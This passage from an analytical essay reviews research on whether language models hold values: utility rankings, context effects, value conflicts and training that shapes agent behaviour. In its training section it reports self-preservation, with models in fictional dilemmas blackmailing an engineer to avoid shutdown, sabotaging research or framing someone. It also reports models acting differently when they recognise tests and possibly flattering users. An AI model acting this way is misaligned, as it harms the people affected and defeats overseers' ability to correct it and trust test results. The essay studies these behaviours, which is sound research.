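Human reviewers found that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time, but that doesn't mean the labelled values produced the answers. "Initiative" might describe the job advice as well as "personal agency" does, and we can't tell from the conversation which of them, if either, made a difference. Huang and colleagues define a value only as a consideration that appears to influence a response, and they judge it from patterns in the responses, not from anything inside the model.

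The less common values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. This supports the claim that values are contextual, but perhaps only in the sense that attention to them varies. Claude might give boundaries the same weight everywhere but rarely have reason to mention them when helping with a spreadsheet.

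The values Claude expressed also varied with the user. When Claude supported a value the user had expressed, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is sensitivity to what people need or a habit of telling them what they want to hear. Claude strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations, usually when they wanted something harmful or unethical. It was more likely to name its values when it resisted or redirected the user. This fits the claim that values justify actions, if that claim only describes how agents defend what they do.

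Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between values in *Growth First, Care Second?*, using 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o labelled both options in each dilemma with the main value behind them, and the researchers sorted the labels into four broad groups that resemble the four sides of Schwartz's circle. Three models, including GPT-4o, then had to choose an option without explaining why. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

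When groups of values conflicted, all three models chose benevolence and connection least often. They preferred exploration and growth to it in every forum, although the difference could have been due to chance for one model in one forum. The models chose security more often in the women's forum than in the careers forum, and growth less often.

The models resolve conflicts consistently in these results, but the pattern could have several explanations. If most people who post about a friendship are in a bad one, advising them to leave may express concern for them rather than a low opinion of friendship. The differences between forums may also come from the dilemmas, since a dispute with a violent partner is riskier than a change of career. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning one value to each option is a simplification. Someone might stay in a small town both for stability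 and for their parents' sake.

### Consistent rankings of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models rank states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

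They then looked for a set of numbers that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency between answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. For example, if the two averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better one set of numbers predicts all the choices, the more consistent the choices are.

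Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o chose as if one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may answer, when asked outright, that it does not prefer one country's people to another's, so its answers can contradict its choices.

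The evidence for a consistent overall ranking is strong, but the account claims that each value has its own ranking. A single utility for each outcome can't show whether it comes from separate rankings by security, freedom and comfort. Forced choices also can't reveal gaps in a ranking, because someone who can't rank a free country against a secure one will still type "A" or "B" if those are the only answers allowed.

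Mazeika and colleagues argue that the rankings are more than repeated opinions from the training data. They could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the model contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses that information when it acts.

The rankings also change with the context. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make similar choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. With 50 outcomes, the broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Suppose a model without context treats one life in region A as worth two in region B. A shift of that size would change the two to about five or to 0.8, and at 0.8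 the model would favour region B.

They also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "cooler people" or was more democratic. For each model and trait, they compared the choices between every pair of contexts and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. All five models leaned more towards richer countries when given no context, and more towards poorer ones when writing a video script.

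One could object that a speechwriter also makes different choices for different clients without changing her values. This objection is strongest for the video script, where the model has to speak as the user, and weaker for a school essay, which doesn't require the model to express anyone else's opinions. Either way, a model's preferences measured without a context would poorly predict the trade-offs it makes in a news article.

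### Preferred outcomes and better work

If these rankings motivate models, a model should try harder when its work would bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. In half the prompts, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other half from the bottom third. A panel of other language models then compared the entries without seeing the outcomes at stake.

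They also checked whether anything could improve or worsen the work.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful, against no prize | 40.5% |

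The preferred prizes made almost no difference, and the uncertainty range, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%, which would mean no difference. The other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did. The harmful prizes show that the models didn't ignore what their work would fund.

This is good evidence against treating a model's ranking of outcomes as a set of goals it works towards, but some values may still motivate models. A conscientious translator does equally good work whichever charity receives her fee, because she values doing the job properly. Professionalism, one of the values Huang and colleagues found most often, would produce the same result in models. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional.

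Preferences seem to affect what models choose and recommend. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused. In that work, they found that preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

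Stated values are an unreliable guide to behaviour too. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models expressed with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios. The two consistently failed to match, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about their values. Van den Berg and colleagues found a similar gap in people. But when a model writes out moral reasoning just before it acts, readers may easily assume that the reasoning guided the action.

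### What carries over from training

Developers can train copies of a model on different material and compare how they behave, which psychologists can't do with people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this method to study why older Claude models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

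The obvious remedy, training the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, helped surprisingly little until the examples also included good ethical reasoning. The most efficient training used examples in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a person who asked about a dilemma, rather than facing one itself.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
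|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In an assessment covering more kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

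Documents that explained these principles, together with stories about AIs behaving well, had a similar effect. They reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the documents' benefit lasted through further training that rewarded the model for good answers.

This is the best evidence that something like a value can affect what a model does as an agent. A habit of refusing blackmail would apply only to blackmail, whereas a value should also apply to situations the model wasn't trained on. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give another reason to distinguish values from habits. They trained models first on documents about how the models should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values in new cases, depending on the documents.

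Anthropic's researchers have since become more cautious about this effect. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which training on dilemmas like those in the tests also generalised poorly. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has acquired a general value just because it behaves well in the situations used to train it.

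It's also unclear what the training changed. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on Anthropic's principles, models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it plays. If so, some of the values may belong to the character, and an unfamiliar prompt could bring out a different character.

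Tests can mislead as well, because models sometimes recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often tried to work out what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often each would misbehave.

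### What depends on the meaning of "value"

Huang and colleagues chose a definition of values that doesn't require them to decide what goes on inside a model. Several of the six claims hold fairly easily under that definition, but in a weaker sense than the psychologists meant.

| Claim about values | Does the evidence support it for language models? | What it amounts to if a value is only a pattern in behaviour |
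|---|---|---|
| They motivate goals | Partly: training on principles changes what agents do, but preferred outcomes don't improve their work | Past behaviour helps to predict new behaviour |
| They justify actions | Only as a description | Models cite values, especially when they resist a request |
| They legitimise goals | Only as a description, and hardly anyone has tested it | Models call some goals acceptable and others not |
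| They rank states of the world | Yes for one overall ranking; separate rankings for each value remain untested | Choices fit a consistent order |
| They are contextual | Yes | Labels and trade-offs vary with the task |
| They may conflict | Yes, if the labels are right | Some kinds of option usually beat others |

The first claim, that values motivate goals, is the hardest to support for language models. If "Claude values honesty" just means that Claude usually gives honest answers, it describes those answers but can't explain them. An explanation needs a cause that existed before the answer and would have produced a different answer if the cause had been different. The training experiments suggest that there is such a cause, but they don't identify it. Reading a model's written reasoning may not identify it either, and Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better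 than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The claims about justification and legitimacy face the problem that Karl's refusal raised. In one test, a model that chose blackmail reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so if shut down. Citing that goal didn't make the blackmail acceptable. A model trained on ethical advice concluded that a good goal doesn't justify every means, which is a much better argument, whether or not the model holds any values.

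Psychologists and philosophers usually require more than a consistent pattern of choices before they say that someone values something. For Schwartz and Scheffler, valuing involves feeling, and none of these studies measured whether a model feels anything. A model might still fit the list by Noriega and colleagues, which doesn't mention feeling. Whether the model cares about anything is a separate question. Consistent choices can't settle it, because even a simple sorting program is consistent, and people are often inconsistent about things they care about a great deal.
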